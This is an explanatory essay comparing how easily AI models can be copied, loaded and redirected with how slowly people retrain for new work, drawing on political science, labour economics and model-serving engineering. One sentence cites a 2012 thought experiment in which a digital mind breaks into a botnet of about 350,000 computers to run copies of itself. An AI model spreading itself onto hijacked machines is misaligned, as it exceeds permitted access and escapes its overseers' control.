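# Copying and retargeting AI systems: is AI cognition more fungible than human talent?

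## What fungibility means and why AI is said to have more of it

Fungibility is the degree to which someone can move a resource from one use to another without losing value. Money is the standard example, because twenty euros set aside for lunch can buy a twenty-euro haircut instead. Few other resources are as fungible. A dentist can become an airline pilot, but only after years of training, during which they are of limited use in either job. The time, money and performance lost in such a move are its switching cost. A resource with a higher switching cost is less fungible.

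Since at least 2012, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that machine cognition, the thinking work that computers do, is much closer to the money end of this scale than human talent is. A company with a trained AI model can copy it, assign the copies to different jobs, and run more of them whenever it has computers to spare. A hospital can't do the same with a trained surgeon. If these writers are right, whoever controls a large stock of AI could redirect skilled work on a scale that no employer or government has ever managed. But the claim combines several operations that work differently and have different costs: copying a model, giving it new instructions, retraining it, running more copies of it, and moving the computers themselves.

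"Fungible" can mean substitutable, as when one banknote replaces another, or convertible, as when someone exchanges a banknote for bread. Guzzini (2010) counts both as forms of fungibility in *Power analysis*, a set of encyclopedia entries on power in international politics. The AI debate concerns both substitution (whether one copy of a model is as good as the next) and conversion (whether a model that writes software could also do the accounts).

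### Baldwin and Art on military power

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether power is fungible, that is, whether a country with a powerful army also gets its way on trade, exchange rates and votes at the United Nations. Balance-of-power theories, for example, depend on the answer. As Guzzini explains, they add up each state's different resources into one total, which is only meaningful if tanks and trade surpluses can substitute for one another.

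David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), argued that resources that give a country power in one area mostly cannot be used in another. He defined power as A getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do. "France is powerful" is therefore incomplete until the speaker gives the scope (which part of B's behaviour A can affect) and the domain (which Bs A can affect, and how many). In a later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin noted that Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea, and that Russia's domain is smaller than the Soviet Union's was.

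Much of the 1979 article is about failed predictions. The United States had lost in Vietnam to a far weaker opponent, and a popular explanation was that it had the power but lacked the will or skill to use it. Guzzini points out that this explanation fits any outcome, because one can always say that the loser lacked the will. Baldwin preferred to say that the resources were suited to something else, as with a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they may be no help in rescuing at short notice a ship like the *Pueblo*, which North Korea seized from the American navy in 1968. A resource can even become a liability when its owner uses it for a different purpose, as in Baldwin's example of a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens the voters with nuclear attack.

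He thought some resources were more fungible than others, and suggested that one could rank them by how many situations, people and purposes they work for. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises would rank near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. But no political resource was nearly as fungible as money, because politics has no common unit of value or medium of exchange. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but there is no market in which to trade a nuclear deterrent for leadership of the Third World.

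Robert Art (1996) disagreed in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, arguing that military force does carry over to other issues. He and Baldwin debated the question in *Security Studies*, Baldwin in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) and Art in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

Art and Baldwin disagree partly about quantity. Art, like the theorist Kenneth Waltz, suggested that power becomes more fungible as a state has more of it. Baldwin replied that rich people can buy more than poor people, but their dollars are no more fungible. He seems right that fungibility concerns what someone can do with a given amount of a resource. Having more of a resource is easy to confuse with having a more fungible one, because a state with troops to spare can send some to do a task they are bad at and still get it done.

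Capabilities are also hard to measure. According to Guzzini, Art insisted that even without a clean measure, it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes have a rough sense of one another's capabilities. Guzzini replies that such estimates are conventions, which work as long as the leaders share them. The figure "a million AI engineers" presents the same difficulty. It is also a total, and it is not very informative unless the engineers can substitute for one another and for human engineers.

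### Weights, instances and compute

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, have it predict each next piece, and adjust the weights slightly to make the correct piece more likely. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and follows instructions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and copying this file copies the model, including every skill it learned in training.

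Running the finished model is called inference. The model processes text as tokens, units that are somewhat shorter than a word on average. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text the model is using at any point, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output, is called its context. Inference ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights.

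An instance is one running session of a model with its own context. If one customer asks a model to translate a lease while another asks it to find a bug in a program, they are using two instances of the same weights, and neither instance has the other's text. When writers talk about "copies" of an AI, they usually mean instances, and only occasionally a second file of the weights. Duplicating the file happens once and costs little, whereas an instance uses chips and electricity for as long as it runs.

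Compute is the general word for computing capacity. People measure it in operations, chips, or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Training and inference both use compute. So do agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. When most people speak of AI workers, they mean agents.

### The argument and the four senses of "fungible"

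With these terms the argument is short:

1. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it at little cost.
2. Each copy can work on a different task.
3. Assigning more compute raises the number of copies at work.
4. Human talent has none of these properties to the same degree.

So AI cognition is more fungible than human talent.

The conclusion is comparative, so it would hold even if AI systems were quite hard to copy and retarget, provided that people are harder still to move. It therefore depends on premise 4, that people are slow and expensive to move, as much as on the other three premises together. That premise is less obvious than it looks. Nobody can copy an anaesthetist, but hospitals replace one anaesthetist with another at every change of shift, and a competent office worker takes on new tasks by instruction every day. How slow and expensive it is to move people is an empirical question.

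Baldwin's remark about the rich person's dollar is an objection to premise 3. An owner who runs ten thousand copies instead of a hundred has more AI labour, but that labour is no easier to move. The premise shows that computers are fungible if the owner took the extra chips from another use, and only that money is fungible if the owner bought new ones.

"Fungible" covers at least four kinds of substitution, and a resource can allow one without the others.

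Copies of an AI system can be substituted for each other like banknotes. Two instances with the same weights and context will do equally good work, apart from some randomness in how they pick tokens, so either can take the job. Licences and standard procedures make human professionals only roughly interchangeable. Instances are most interchangeable when they start. After one has spent a day on a lawsuit and the other a day on a bridge design, their contexts differ, and swapping them means handing over the files.

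Substitution between tasks is separate from copying. The owner of a chess program can make a million perfect copies of it, but they can only play chess. A village handyman who mends roofs, pumps and fences is useful almost anywhere, even though there is only one of him. Baldwin's "scope" falls under substitution between tasks, which depends on how much of a skill is still useful when the job changes.

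Another kind of substitution is between uses of compute. A company may move chips from training a new model to serving customers, or from serving customers to research. The hardware can be highly fungible even when the models are narrow, since the same machines might run a chess program and then a weather forecast. It can also fail to be fungible when the models are general, since a chip designed only for mining bitcoin can't run a language model.

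The last kind is substitution over time, in which capacity at one moment takes the place of capacity at another. A developer can store a model's weights on a disk for five years and then run the model with its skills intact, whereas a surgeon who has not operated for five years would probably have lost some skill. Computing time cannot be stored, so an unused chip-hour is lost, as is a surgeon's unused afternoon.

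The premises bear on these four differently. Cheap copying (premise 1) supports substitution between copies but not between tasks. Premise 2 is the claim that substitution between tasks is possible, so it needs evidence about what models can do. Extra compute (premise 3) concerns hardware. None of the premises concerns time, although people who make the argument often rely on it.

### Who has made the argument

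Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) contains most of the argument that AI would be more fungible than human talent. It discusses hypothetical artificial general intelligence and "uploads", which are human minds transferred to a computer. Sotala began with the time and money needed to produce a worker. A child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A digital mind could be copied very quickly, at no cost beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Sotala took the economics from Robin Hanson, who had been writing about copyable minds since 1994. Hanson reasoned that owners would keep copying whichever mind works for the lowest wage, until a copy earns no more than its hardware costs to maintain.

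Sotala also worked out a number of copies, and the calculation shows how premise 3 works. He imagined a digital mind that breaks into as many personal computers as the largest estimate for a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), about 350,000. At the time some 290,000 computers in the volunteer science project Folding@home together reached around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 350,000 of them would reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Sotala assumed that future machines would be a hundred times faster, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and that one mind needs 10¹³. Then

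number of copies = total compute ÷ compute per copy = (1.2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ 10¹³ = 12,000.

More compute allows more copies, but how many depends on how much compute each copy needs, which nobody knew in 2012. The estimates Sotala collected for a mind that need not imitate the brain include 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ operations per second, while the likely range for an upload was 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. The same botnet could run more than a million copies if each needed 10¹¹ operations per second, but could not run even one that needed 10¹⁸.

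Sotala also wrote that copying part of a mind is a special case of copying the whole, so a mind that had mastered a skill could pass it to all the others as a self-contained module. Switching tasks would then take roughly as much effort as sending a file. He added that this works only to the extent that skills can be separated into modules, and that copying also requires enough hardware. He called the extent to which digital minds could realize these advantages an open question.

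Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) is a work of moral philosophy about what claims mass-produced minds might have on the world's resources if they were conscious. Rapid reproduction is one way those claims could grow very large. Like Sotala, Shulman and Bostrom took fast and exact copying to be a basic feature of software, given the hardware. They added that manufacturers can build more hardware quickly as long as its output covers the cost, so the existing stock of chips limits copying only temporarily. An owner can also delete a digital mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition in its place, and they expected economic pressure to make such replacements very frequent. This is fungibility of the hardware more than of the mind, because the chips are put to better use while the old mind is deleted.

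Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the resources used to train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. If so, a developer with enough compute to train a powerful model already has most of what it takes to deploy it on a huge scale.

Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, made the boldest version of the claim in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel argued that firms today struggle to hire and train talent, whereas a firm whose talent is an AI could copy its best engineer a million times, with judgement and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and put them on a thousand projects at once. It could afford to train its AI far more deeply than any employee, because the cost would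 be spread across thousands of copies. Filling a role would then cost only as much as the compute it uses. Patel was 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and described the essay as "shooting-the-shit".

Patel wrote in the essay that an extra copy of a top engineer would cost pennies, but also that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on inference for a single AI chief executive. Both could be true, since making a copy and running it are separate expenses, but only the low cost of copying makes the labour seem nearly free. He also expected the copies to specialize a good deal. He thought that facts take up little space in a model's weights, so every model might know about both physics and plumbing, whereas complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up a lot. A firm that specializes its copies to save on running costs gives up some of their fungibility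 between tasks.

Another reason for caution about the essay is that Patel was writing about AI that can do basically anything a human can do, and premise 2 is true of such a system by definition. Sotala, and Shulman and Bostrom, also wrote about minds that did not yet exist, so their work cannot show how far the skills of present models transfer from one job to another.

In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (April 2026), Katja Grace called AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor" and compared the change to the move from picking wild plants to growing them. Thinking used to come only from human brains. People could get more of it by increasing the population, which also increased the need for thought, or by improving concepts and tools, which still needed a human brain to use them. Grace's main point is about quantity, so Baldwin's objection applies to it as well, because cognitive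 labour could be cheap and plentiful but still hard to move.

Grace's argument about ownership bears more directly on fungibility. Every person is born with one brain's worth of thinking and keeps part of it back from employers, if only because it is hard to sell it all. AI labour doesn't start out with an owner of this kind, so an unlimited amount of it could in principle work for one buyer. The consequences for power would depend on who can give the copies orders. But Grace also expected developers to build much of this labour as agents with their own goals, and nobody knows much about what those goals would be. If she is right, the comparison with money fails in a way the numbered argument leaves out, because an agent, unlike a banknote, might have preferences about the work it is given.

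## How quickly people can be moved to new work

Moving people to new work is slow and expensive in some cases but not in others. A hotel receptionist can learn to take group bookings in an afternoon but would need more than a decade to become a surgeon. The switching cost has four parts: employer and worker have to find each other, someone has to train the newcomer, the newcomer produces less than an experienced colleague for a while, and any skills the new job doesn't require go unused.

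### Training physicians and fighter pilots

Becoming a physician in the United States typically takes 11 to 16 years, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *What To Consider as You Decide on a Career in Medicine*. That includes four years of college, four of medical school, and three to eight of residency, when new doctors train in a specialty while treating patients. The median cost of four years of medical school, including living expenses, is $297,745 at a public school for state residents and $408,150 at a private one, according to Northwestern University. These figures exclude the cost of college and the salary the student could have earned elsewhere.

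Some of those years depend on national custom. British students can enter medical school straight from secondary school, without four years of college first. The American figure is also the time it takes to enter medicine from outside the field. A surgeon who wants to become a psychiatrist keeps the medical degree and usually needs only a second residency.

Fighter pilots take less time to train and cost far more. Air Force officials estimate that training takes about two years and costs $3 million to $11 million, depending on the aircraft, according to *Air Force, Navy, and Marine Corps Pilot Staffing Levels* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Training a pilot who can lead combat missions takes about five years, according to the same report. Training other military pilots can cost much less. The RAND Corporation's estimates, in 2018 dollars,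 include $1.1 million for the C-17 transport and $10.9 million for the F-22 fighter, as reprinted in Sandboxx News' *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (2023).

Pilots spend surprisingly little of this time flying. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, says it takes 250 flying hours and 60 simulator sorties to turn someone with more than a year of basic instruction into an F-35 flight leader. Her figures appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fixes to Pilot ‘Crisis’ Tied to Fleet Size, Flying Hours, Reserves*. At forty hours a week, 250 hours would take just over six weeks. Even if each flying hour requires several more of planning and review, pilots seem to need less than five years to learn, and to spend much of the time waiting for a chance to practise.

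The Air Force has not been able to speed this up. Penney's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025) reports a shortage of roughly 2,000 pilots that has lasted more than twenty years. The service needs 1,500 new pilots a year, a goal that Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting readiness* (2025) describes as a "persistent struggle". Penney blames the shortage on too few aircraft to train on and too few experienced pilots to fly with the new ones. The shortage makes itself worse, because the missing pilots would have been instructors. Her remedy is a larger fleet, as might be expected from someone whose institute belongs to an association that campaigns for a stronger Air Force. But the point about instructors doesn't depend on that remedy, and it applies to any skill that people learn mainly from those who already have it.

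### Pilots in the Second World War

The same country once trained pilots much faster. Between July 1939 and August 1945, the Army Air Forces, the predecessor of today's Air Force, graduated about 193,000 pilots, according to the official history edited by Wesley Craven and James Cate. That is an average of about 31,000 a year, roughly twenty times the present goal. In the middle of the war, flying school had three stages of nine or ten weeks each, so a bank clerk could qualify as a pilot in well under a year, including the preparatory course. He would then spend a few more months learning to fly a particular combat aircraft.

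This is strong evidence that a determined government can redirect people quickly, but weaker evidence that it can redirect skill. Most of the recruits were young men without long careers behind them, so little expertise went unused. The aircraft were simpler than an F-35. The Army also accepted a great deal of waste, with more than 120,000 trainees, or about two in five, failing to finish.

The speed also depended on having instructors. The United States began expanding its flying schools before it entered the war, and it brought many experienced pilots home to teach. Germany and Japan did worse. Penney writes that an air force without enough experienced pilots in reserve reaches a tipping point, after which its losses mount and it becomes less effective, and that both countries reached it. They could still find new pilots, but these were poor substitutes for the ones who had died.

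### Brooks's law

Software managers have the same trouble with teaching new staff. Frederick Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but gave an example of how it could happen.

Suppose a job needs 12 person-months of work, and a manager gives it to three people for four months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate was right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs 4.5 people and adds two newcomers to the original three. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so only two people do planned work that month, and seven person-months remain. The five trained people have one month to do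 it, so the project still finishes late.

On these numbers alone, the newcomers help a little. The team of five would finish after about 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed five months. But Brooks added that someone has to divide the work again, that some finished work is lost, and that testing takes longer. Three person-months of this extra work would cancel the gain, and any more would make the project later than if the manager had hired nobody. Communication also takes more time. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so growing the team from three to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten.

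Brooks's law applies mainly to late projects whose parts depend on one another. Two extra fruit pickers don't slow down a harvest, and two extra programmers at the start of a long project have time to make up for the work lost to training them. Of the two causes Brooks gave, the need to teach newcomers comes from the way people learn, but coordination might slow down a team of AI copies as well.

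### What workers lose when they lose their jobs

Economists can't easily observe directly how much skill goes unused when someone changes jobs, so they look at how pay changes for people who had to switch. The best-known study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), found that long-serving workers who left failing firms later earned about 25 percent less per year.

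Jacobson and colleagues had records of quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workforce, together with information about the workers' firms. Their working paper of 1992 explains the design. They selected people who had been with one employer for at least six years, and compared those who left between 1980 and 1986 with those who stayed. Some leavers might have quit, or lost their jobs for doing them badly, which would distort the comparison. So the main results concern firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its peak of the late 1970s, where most people who left had little choice. The statistical model was roughly

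earnings in a quarter = the worker's own usual level + the general level that quarter + an effect of age and sex + an effect of being *k* quarters before or after the job loss.

The last term measures the gap between what workers earned and what they would have earned had they kept their jobs, for each quarter from five years before the loss to more than six years after it. Pay began to slip about three years before workers lost their jobs. It showed little sign of recovery after the third year following the loss, and after six years these workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected. Allowing each worker's pay to grow at its own rate made the estimated loss larger, so the loss did not arise simply because firms had let go of people whose pay was growing slowly.

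The losses also depended on where people went. Manufacturing workers who found a job in the same narrow industry earned 20 percent less than expected six years on. Those who moved to a different industry within manufacturing earned 18 percent less, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Since workers who stayed in the same narrow industry still had roughly half the loss of those who left manufacturing, that half can't come from learning a new kind of work. The figures also track moves between industries, not occupations, so a bookkeeper who leaves a steelworks for a hospital counts as having moved even though the work is the same.

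Economists have also measured the distance between occupations by comparing the tasks people do in them. In *How General Is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) found that skills were more portable than earlier research had assumed. People tended to move to occupations with similar tasks, especially as they gained experience. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that time spent in the last occupation affected current pay more when the old and new occupations were similar. Both results suggest that a worker with twenty years in a trade has more to lose than a beginner from moving to very different work.

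Later studies of other states mostly found somewhat smaller losses than in Pennsylvania. *The Firms Role in Displaced Workers Earnings Losses* (Moore and Scott-Clayton) estimated that workers in Ohio who lost their jobs in the mid-2000s earned 22 percent less four years later. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek 2010) found a loss of at most 15 percent after six years in Connecticut, and attributed the difference to Pennsylvania's unusually high share of people on unemployment benefits. Part of the loss is unrelated to skill, because some firms pay more than others for the same work. Losing such an employer accounted for 24 percent of the long-run loss in Ohio and 17 percent in Washington State, where *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury 2018) studied people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession.

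Losses also vary widely around these averages. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, looked at West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005 and found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses heavily influenced the average. In the full paper, *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), they compare workers of the same age, sex and education who had lost their jobs at the same firm. Those who lost almost nothing had quickly switched industry, occupation and especially region, while those who lost most eventually made about as many switches, but slowly. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found something similar in American data: workers who spent little or no time without a job lost nothing on average, while those out of work for long had large and lasting losses.

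The people who changed occupation fastest came out well, which suggests that changing occupation is not ruinous in itself. Speed alone may not explain their success, because they may also have had better contacts or skills that the data don't record. For many workers, searching for a new job seems to account for more of the switching cost than retraining does.

An employer bears very little of this. A company that closes a call centre and opens a warehouse can dismiss the clerks and hire packers. It pays for severance, recruitment and a few weeks of training, while the clerks lose earnings. So a firm comparing AI with human staff would count a much lower switching cost for people than a government that also has to consider the clerks' losses.

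### Changing tasks within a job

Most changes of work happen inside a job, where no one records them. A restaurant manager might interview a cook, unblock a sink, calm an angry customer and do the payroll in one day, and each switch takes her a few minutes. People also learn new tasks from very few examples. A waiter who has watched a colleague split a bill twice can usually do it himself the third time. He remembers it the next day without any separate training, whereas using a language model ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged.

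This flexibility comes from a long upbringing. Sotala counted that upbringing as a cost of human labour, but it also gives adults the general competence to pick up new tasks so easily. Patel's firm full of copied engineers looks less impressive when compared with a person who only needs to be told what to do next than with one who has to enter a new profession. The restaurant manager's main limitation is that she can do only one of her tasks at a time.

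| Move | Time | Cost | What carries over | Nearest AI operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task in the same job | Minutes to days | A colleague's time | Almost everything | New instructions |
| Same industry, after a layoff | Depends on the search | 20% lower earnings after six years (manufacturing, Jacobson and colleagues) | Most of the trade, but little knowledge of the old firm | New documents in the context |
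| Out of manufacturing, after a layoff | Depends on the search | 38% lower earnings after six years (Jacobson and colleagues) | General skills, and sometimes the occupation | New instructions or further training |
| Civilian to fighter pilot today | About 2 years, or 5 to lead missions (GAO) | $3–11 million | Little | Further training, or copying a model that has the skill |
| School-leaver to physician | 11–16 years (AAMC) | About $298,000–408,000 for medical school alone (Northwestern University) | General schooling | Further training, or copying a model that has the skill |

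## What it takes to copy a model, and what the copy lacks

An operator can set up a second running copy of an AI model in a few minutes, whereas a second physician takes as long to train as the first. The operator sends the weights file to a machine, loads the weights into its chips' memory, prepares the software that will run them, and opens a session. If a machine already has the model loaded, setting up another copy takes less than a second.

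### Moving the weights

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study of how much inference the world's chips can do, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has a trillion weights of 4 bits (half a byte) each, so the file takes up

10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes (GB).

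A file of about 500 GB would fit on a portable disk. Copying it takes roughly its size divided by the speed of the slowest connection on the way. A 400-gigabit link between two machines carries 50 GB per second, so the copy would take 10 seconds. From a disk that reads 5 GB per second, it would take 100 seconds. Moonshot's newer model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026) gives its file size as 1.56 terabytes (TB) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Copying that file would take 31 seconds over the same link and a little over five minutes from the same disk.

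Real systems come close to these figures if the software is good. Fu, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *ServerlessLLM*, a system that starts models on demand, and it predicts loading times with almost the same formula:

loading time = *q* + *n*/*b*,

where *q* is the wait while other models load, *n* is the size of the file and *b* is the speed of the slowest connection. When the system loaded models from disk, its predictions were off by no more than 40 milliseconds. The formula also works for a slow network. A small model of 6.7 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 13.4 GB, should take 107 seconds to cross a 1-gigabit link, and in one of their tests it took 114.

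Ordinary software can load a model much more slowly than the disks allow. Llama-2-70B, a file of about 130 GB, took 84 seconds to load from disks that read 12 GB per second and could have delivered it in about 11 seconds. The standard program read the weights piece by piece and copied them twice. Fu and colleagues instead read the file in large blocks, with several reads running at once, and loaded it 8.2 times as fast.

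Developers need to copy weights quickly during reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to the results, so the running instances need new weights repeatedly. Moonshot AI published its own tool for this, *Checkpoint Engine*. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several methods, and vLLM (2026), a project that makes widely used software for running models, reported another. All three timed weight updates for Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion weights, which takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per weight or 2 TB at 16.

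| How the weights travel | Size | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From disk | 1 TB | Several minutes | LMSYS |
| Broadcast from a few machines | 1 TB | 53 seconds | LMSYS |
| Broadcast to 256 chips | 1 TB | 16 seconds | Moonshot AI |
| Direct transfer, on 384 chips | 2 TB | 7.5 seconds | vLLM |
| Direct transfer, many machines sending at once | 1 TB | 7.2 seconds | LMSYS |
| Direct transfer with software from the company Perplexity | 1 TB | 1.2 seconds | LMSYS |

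A single 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 20 seconds to transfer 1 TB. The quickest methods are faster because many machines each send part of the weights over their own links.

Making more copies at once adds little time. In Moonshot AI's tests, one instance spread over 16 chips received the weights in 14.4 seconds, while sixteen such instances, on 256 chips, received them in 16.0 seconds. A flying school can't do this, because sixteen students need far more instructors and aircraft than one.

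### Preparing the server

The times in the table are for machines on which the software was already running. A start from nothing, called a cold start, takes longer. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for those with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Once a model was ready, it began to answer a typical request in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds.

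Moving the weights can be a small part of a cold start. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that it took 5 to 11 percent of the time for models with 1 to 14 billion weights. One of these models took 74.3 seconds to start, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights. The software spent most of the rest starting its own programs, translating the model into efficient instructions for the chips, and measuring how much memory was left for sessions. Loading took a much larger share of the time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, partly because they used larger models and had saved the translated instructions from an earlier start. For a model with 30 billion weights, building the model and loading its weights took 58 of 107 seconds.

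Engineers can copy much of this preparation too. When Kim and colleagues had two servers prepare the same model independently, the results were almost identical and took up only megabytes. Letting other servers reuse one server's results cut cold starts from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves a recording of the operations that the chips perform to produce a token, which reduced the initialization time of a model with 235 billion weights from ten minutes to 3.9 seconds. Both systems are research prototypes, but they suggest that most of the waiting comes from how the software is written, and that engineers can remove it.

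### Starting another instance on a loaded server

An operator can usually run another instance without another copy of the weights, because chips process many sessions together in a batch. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they use them to compute the next token for every session in the batch.

Each session needs its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets an instance use its context without recomputing it. Epoch AI calculated that a session with 8,000 tokens of context adds about 280 megabytes of KV cache to Kimi K2.6, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. A rack of 72 chips would process those tokens in about a millisecond. Each added session would increase the rack's total output, up to about 870 sessions sharing one loaded copy of the weights. These calculations assume ideal hardware, and real chips are slower, but starting an instance would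 take very little computing and memory even if the figures were off by a factor of ten.

### Training once and deploying many copies

The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many copies its owner later runs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on Patel's essay, derived a formula from this in a March 2025 article for Epoch AI. Let *T* be the compute spent on training, *I* the compute spent on inference, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output, such as lines of code of a given quality.

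They assumed that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. Output is then proportional to inference compute:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*,

where *g*(*T*) is how much a model trained with compute *T* produces per unit of inference compute.

They also assumed that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. A developer can train a small model for unusually long, so that it performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run. Or the developer can save on training and have the model attempt each problem many times, keeping the best answer. Suppose that someone who divides training compute by *x* has to multiply inference compute by *x^c* to get the same output:

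*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x^c*).

This holds for any *x*, so we can set *x* equal to *T*. The right-hand side becomes *f*(1, *I* × *T^c*), which by the first equation is *g*(1) × *I* × *T^c*. Since *g*(1) is a constant,

output is proportional to *I* × *T^c*.

Doubling both training and inference compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^*c*, or 2^(1+*c*). The extra inference compute doubles output because twice as many copies can run. The extra training compute multiplies it by 2^*c* because each copy gets more done with the same inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated *c* at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty", and with that value output rises fourfold. If *c* were 0.5, output would rise by a factor of 2.8, and if extra training made no difference (*c* = 0), it would double.

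The trade-off between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that it only needs to hold while the ratio of training to inference compute stays within some range. A developer can add inference compute until the ratio reaches one end of the range, exchange some of it for training compute until the ratio reaches the other end, and then start again. They accepted that this cycle must eventually stop, because no amount of training will let a model produce an original token with less than about one operation. The gains therefore last for a limited but unknown number of doublings.

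The formula also assumes fixed prices. If AI systems wrote a hundred times as much software, its price would presumably fall, and the value of the output would rise by less than the formula implies. The assumption that output is linear in the number of copies may be wrong too, since a thousand copies working on one problem could duplicate much of each other's work.

They used the same formula to describe an economy in which AI systems make computer chips. More chips allow both more copies and better training, so growth keeps accelerating. But they called this a toy model, and it assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy reinvests everything it produces.

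An owner who trains a model for a new job pays for that training once, however many copies then do the job, so the switching cost per worker falls as the number of copies grows. At the US Air Force's estimate of $3 million to $11 million each, 2,000 new fighter pilots cost $6 billion to $22 billion to train. If a model could learn to fly the same missions, training it might cost more than training any one pilot, but it would cost the same for 2,000 aircraft as for one.

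### What stays behind

The weights contain what a model learned in training. An agent at work also uses its context, its accounts, the people it deals with and some equipment, and none of these are in the weights file.

When an agent has spent a week on a company's tax return, a second instance of the same model starts without the receipts, the accountant's corrections or the reason for leaving out the Danish subsidiary. If someone saved this material, the second instance can be given it in a moment; otherwise it has to start the work again.

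Copying an agent doesn't automatically give the copy the same access, because other people set the rules for accounts and permissions. Anyone who has a password can copy it, but a bank may allow only one session per user, and a hospital may insist on approving each user of its records separately. If an agent has permission to spend €10,000, starting a second instance doesn't raise the limit to €20,000.

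Working relationships also depend on the other party. A supplier who has dealt with an agent for a year may ship its orders without asking for payment in advance. A copy can have the entire correspondence in its context, but the supplier decides whether to treat it the same way. The owner can run a hundred copies of the agent, but the supplier can take only so many calls in an afternoon.

The most obvious thing a copy lacks is its own hardware. Each instance needs some chip capacity, and many jobs need other equipment too. A second copy of a model that runs a laboratory robot needs a second robot or has to wait to use the first. In the pilot example, Penney's complaint about too few aircraft would still apply, at least to the flying.

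New human employees also arrive without most of these things. A fresh instance is like a very capable employee on the first day, except that it can read a long handover file in seconds. In Brooks's example, an experienced programmer spent a month training two newcomers. Few teams write everything down, but if this one had, new instances might have needed almost none of that training.

### Branching a session

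An operator can avoid some of these losses by copying the session as well as the model. Inference doesn't ordinarily change the weights, so sessions of the same model differ in the text of their contexts and in the KV cache, which the software can rebuild from that text.

Fu and colleagues used this to move a session from one server to another while it was writing an answer. The text of a session typically takes up tens to hundreds of kilobytes, while its KV cache takes up one to tens of gigabytes, so they sent only the text. The new server loads the model, receives the text and rebuilds the KV cache. Rebuilding is quick because chips process existing tokens in parallel. Rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about as long as writing 100 new ones. Meanwhile the old server keeps writing, then sends the text it has added. The two repeat this until the gap is small enough for the new server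 to take over. Saving everything in the server's memory and moving that instead typically takes tens of seconds or even minutes.

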